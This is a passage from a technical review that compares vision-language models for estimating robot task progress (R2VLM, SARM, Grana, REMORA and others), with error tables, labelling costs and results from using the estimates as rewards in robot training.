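The table compares versions of R2VLM with a fine-tuned GVL that receives the video so far. All have 7 billion parameters. The last two columns measure the error in the estimated change in progress from one clip to the next, which matters when that change serves as a reward.

| Version | MAE, ALFRED | MAE, Ego4D | Error in change, ALFRED | Error in change, Ego4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
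| GVL, fine-tuned | 6.2 | 26.8 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| R2VLM, reinforcement learning only | 7.2 | 23.6 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| R2VLM, written examples only | 2.8 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| R2VLM, both | 2.2 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

A training video has about 11 clips in ALFRED and 9 in Ego4D, so an estimate that never changed would be off by roughly 9 points per clip on ALFRED and 11 on Ego4D. Compared with that baseline, the changes in fine-tuned GVL's estimates are almost useless as a reward, while R2VLM's are much better. The written examples account for most of this gain. On Ego4D, however, R2VLM's estimate of total progress is still off by 19 points, not far below the 25 points expected from always answering 50%.

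R2VLM's advantage over the version that takes the whole video as input grew with video length. R2VLM's response time stayed constant, while the whole-video version's grew almost in proportion to video length.

A ten-minute episode would require 150 updates at R2VLM's four seconds per clip, compared with about 11 for an average ALFRED video. If each update had a 1% chance of adding a mistake that the model never corrected, 10% of episodes with 11 updates would contain such a mistake, compared with 78% of episodes with 150. The improvement reward may teach the model to fix some mistakes, but if the record wrongly lists the tablet as added, frames taken after the door is shut can't reveal the error.

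### SARM and Grana: learning from labelled subtasks

SARM, Grana and REMORA learn from recordings in which people marked where each subtask begins and ends. SARM predicts which subtask the robot is doing and, separately, how far it has got through that subtask. Cao and colleagues report that SARM's developers found this gave smaller errors on T-shirt folding than REDS, an earlier model whose estimates mostly jumped from one subtask to the next.

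SARM's list of subtasks is built into the model, so a new task needs a new subtask classifier. Its successor, SARM2, covers several tasks through a fixed vocabulary of actions. Neither model accepts a new list of subtasks, such as "plates, bowls, glasses, cutlery, tablet", as text.

Even with subtask information, SARM can misclassify failed episodes. In a test by Li and colleagues, it classified 26 of 30 successful episodes correctly but only 14 of 30 failures. Robometer classified six of the failures correctly, and Robo-Dopamine eight. SARM's training data contained no failed episodes, which may partly explain its result.

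Grana takes a written list of subtasks from the user, such as the five for the dishwasher task. A 4-billion-parameter VLM then picks the unfinished subtask and estimates progress within it. Cao and colleagues trained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to each long task with 15 labelled recordings.

Because Grana can pick the wrong subtask, its training includes wrong picks. The target for progress within a subtask is

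$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the picked subtask is already finished} \\ q & \text{if it is the current one} \\ 0 & \text{if it hasn't started} \end{cases}$$

This limits the error when the model picks the wrong subtask. Suppose half the glasses are loaded, so true progress is 50%, but the model picks the cutlery. If it judged the cutlery half loaded, it would report 70%. If it correctly judges that none of the cutlery is loaded, it reports 60%. If it picks the bowls instead and correctly judges them finished, it reports 40%.

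The labels also mark poor execution and setbacks. When the robot drops a screw, the label for the current subtask goes back to 0, while finished subtasks keep their credit. This works well for a single screw, but if the robot drops the sixth glass while loading a rack, the label falls to 40% even though five glasses are still in place. Listing each glass as its own subtask would avoid this. The formula also has no rule for finished subtasks that are later undone, such as when the robot knocks the plates out of the rack while loading the cutlery.

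Labelling this way takes 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when people give numerical scores and 1.1 minutes when they mark only the subtasks. At 1.5 minutes per minute, labelling 15 recordings of the ten-minute dishwasher task takes almost four hours.

The labels can also help other models. Cao and colleagues trained Robometer with its original targets and with these labels, then checked whether its estimates dropped at a failure and recovered afterwards. Using these labels raised the share of estimates that showed this pattern from 60% to 70% on the airplane task and from 49% to 85% on the car task.

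The table gives the root-mean-square error, measured in subtasks, for five models on five assembly tasks. GPT-6 received the list of subtasks but no training on the tasks, while the other models each trained on 15 recordings per task.

| Task | Subtasks, up to | Grana | Robometer | SARM2 | SARM | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
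| Airplane | 9 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.81 |

Unlike the trained models, GPT-6 lost track of task progress as the number of subtasks grew from 9 to 18, although it had beaten all of them except Grana on the fire truck, the airplane and the red car. The tasks also differ in their parts and camera views, so the number of subtasks may not be why GPT-6 got worse.

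SARM seems to need the most data. With 100 recordings instead of 15, its error fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on the airplane and from 1.12 to 0.54 on the red car. Grana was still more accurate with 15 recordings than SARM was with 100. Part of Grana's advantage comes from its training on short tasks, which reduced its error by 16% to 28% on these two tasks. On the red car, that training only raised how often Grana picked the right subtask from 93% to 95%, so much of the benefit probably came from better estimates within each subtask.

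Grana is also fast. One query takes 0.16 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, so 600 queries for the ten-minute dishwasher video would take about a minute and a half. The same procedure with GPT-6 takes 42 seconds per query, or about seven hours if the queries run one after another. Cao and colleagues give a price of about $38 for a 340-second video, so at that rate the dishwasher video would cost roughly $67.

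### REMORA: remembering images instead of text

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMORA, which runs without a list of subtasks. It was trained on 2,838 labelled recordings of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. For each camera, it keeps eight small sets of numbers, called memory slots, and updates them with every new frame. A learned gate controls how much of the old memory is kept.

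REMORA then assigns a probability to each of 201 progress values between 0 and 1. If two moments in a task look alike, the probabilities can have two peaks. Suppose the dishwasher scene fits either 40% or 80% equally well. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA instead chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{P}_t} \left| z - \hat{y}_{t-1} \right|$$

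where 𝒫ₜ is the set of progress values at the peaks. If the previous estimate was 42%, it chooses 40%. The drawback is that a wrong estimate can keep itself going, because the closest peak may be the wrong one again.

Choosing the closest peak had a large effect only where robots made mistakes. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained a mistake, MAE was 3.3 points with this rule and 6.0 points when the model used the median of its probabilities. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake, MAE was 1.1 points with both methods.

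The memory helped much less. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with four frames from the last tenth of a second, the last second or the last three seconds, MAE on the parcel task was 1.49, 1.20 and 1.14 points respectively, compared with 1.10 with the memory. The three-second window was almost as accurate, but parcel recordings average only about 14 seconds. In a ten-minute task, the relevant event could have happened several minutes earlier.

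The training method is another reason to doubt that the memory would last that long. It doesn't pass error signals from one frame back to earlier ones, so the model learns to store what helps with the current estimate but isn't directly rewarded for storing facts it will need minutes later.

REMORA and SARM trained on the same labels, so their scores are directly comparable.

| Task | Measure | REMORA | SARM |
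|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | MAE | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Parcels | Rank correlation with true progress | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | MAE | 3.31 | 3.47 |
| Bottles | Rank correlation with true progress | 0.959 | 0.978 |

On the bottle task, which has most of the mistakes, REMORA's MAE was only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM ordered the frames better. REMORA's curves were much smoother on both tasks, which matters if a robot uses each small change as a reward.

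REMORA's labels also treat setbacks differently from Grana's. During a mistake, REMORA's label falls as fast as it had been rising. If the robot fumbles a glass for ten seconds, that label drops by less than 2 points, while Grana's drops to its value at the start of the subtask. Scores from the two projects therefore measure agreement with different definitions of lost progress.

### Do robots learn better from these estimates?

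Only some of these designs have been used in robot training. Zhang and colleagues used R2VLM's estimates as rewards for a simulated household robot, and its average success rate across four task lengths rose from 42% to 50%. The rate stayed at 42% when the robot was rewarded only for finished steps, and fell to 37% when the rewards came from the untrained Qwen model.

| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after training with R2VLM rewards |
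|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 23% | 23% |

The gain shrank as the tasks got longer and disappeared at five steps. The robot may have failed too often on long tasks to learn from the rewards, so the shrinking gain doesn't prove that the estimates got worse. The success rates also appear to come from only about 20 tasks per length, so a 5-point gain would be one extra success.

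Cao and colleagues tested real robots on the airplane and red-car tasks, which take three to five minutes. They gave more weight to recorded actions that raised estimated progress. In the first round, the robot succeeded in 58% of attempts on each task with Grana's weights and 42% with equal weights. SARM2's weights were no better than equal weights, with 33% success on the airplane and 42% on the car. The second round started from the best robot of the first. Success with Grana's weights was 75% on the airplane and 67% on the car, compared with 50% and 42% with equal weights.

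Each figure comes from 12 attempts. Over the four comparisons, the robots succeeded in 31 of 48 attempts with Grana's weights and 21 of 48 with equal weights. The difference is about two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Li and colleagues also report that, on precise assembly tasks, their graph-based weights gave steadier gains than SARM's weighting method. The ROVER and ProgressCompass experiments did not include training a robot on the estimates, and Wang and colleagues leave robot training with REMORA to future work.

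### What each design needs

| Design | Labelled recordings | Source of the task plan | Work for the ten-minute example | Length of test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROVER | None | The model, during the video | At least 600 queries | About 10 to 20 s; average 48 s in a later test |
| ProgressCompass | None beyond Robometer's training | The Orienter | Up to 128 frames, about six planning queries and 5 to 40 checks | Average about 20 s |
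| R2VLM | About 25,000 in training | The model, with revisions | 150 clips | Average 22 and 48 s |
| SARM | At least 15 per task in the Grana tests | Built into the model | One estimate per sampled frame | 3 to 5 min |
| Grana | 15 per task, after training on 200 others | The user | 600 queries, about 94 s in total | 3 to 5 min |
| REMORA | 1,081 and 1,757 for its two tasks | Learned from the labels | One memory update per sampled frame | Average about 14 and 25 s |

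Grana has the strongest support for known tasks that a robot repeats often, because its tests include multi-minute episodes and real robots. But it requires a plan and several hours of labelling. It can also use later frames to estimate progress at earlier ones, and Cao and colleagues scored finished recordings in their robot-training experiments, so their results don't show how accurate Grana would be while a robot is still working.

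ProgressCompass is more practical when nobody has labelled the task, if the video is already complete and speed doesn't matter. However, its large gain comes from short episodes that require memory, and its frames would be much further apart in a ten-minute recording. It could make sense to combine the two designs, because subtasks change rarely. A large model could name the current subtask every 30 seconds while Grana scored each second. For a ten-minute recording, that would take 20 calls to GPT-6 instead of 600, or roughly $2 instead of $67, but none of these studies tested it.
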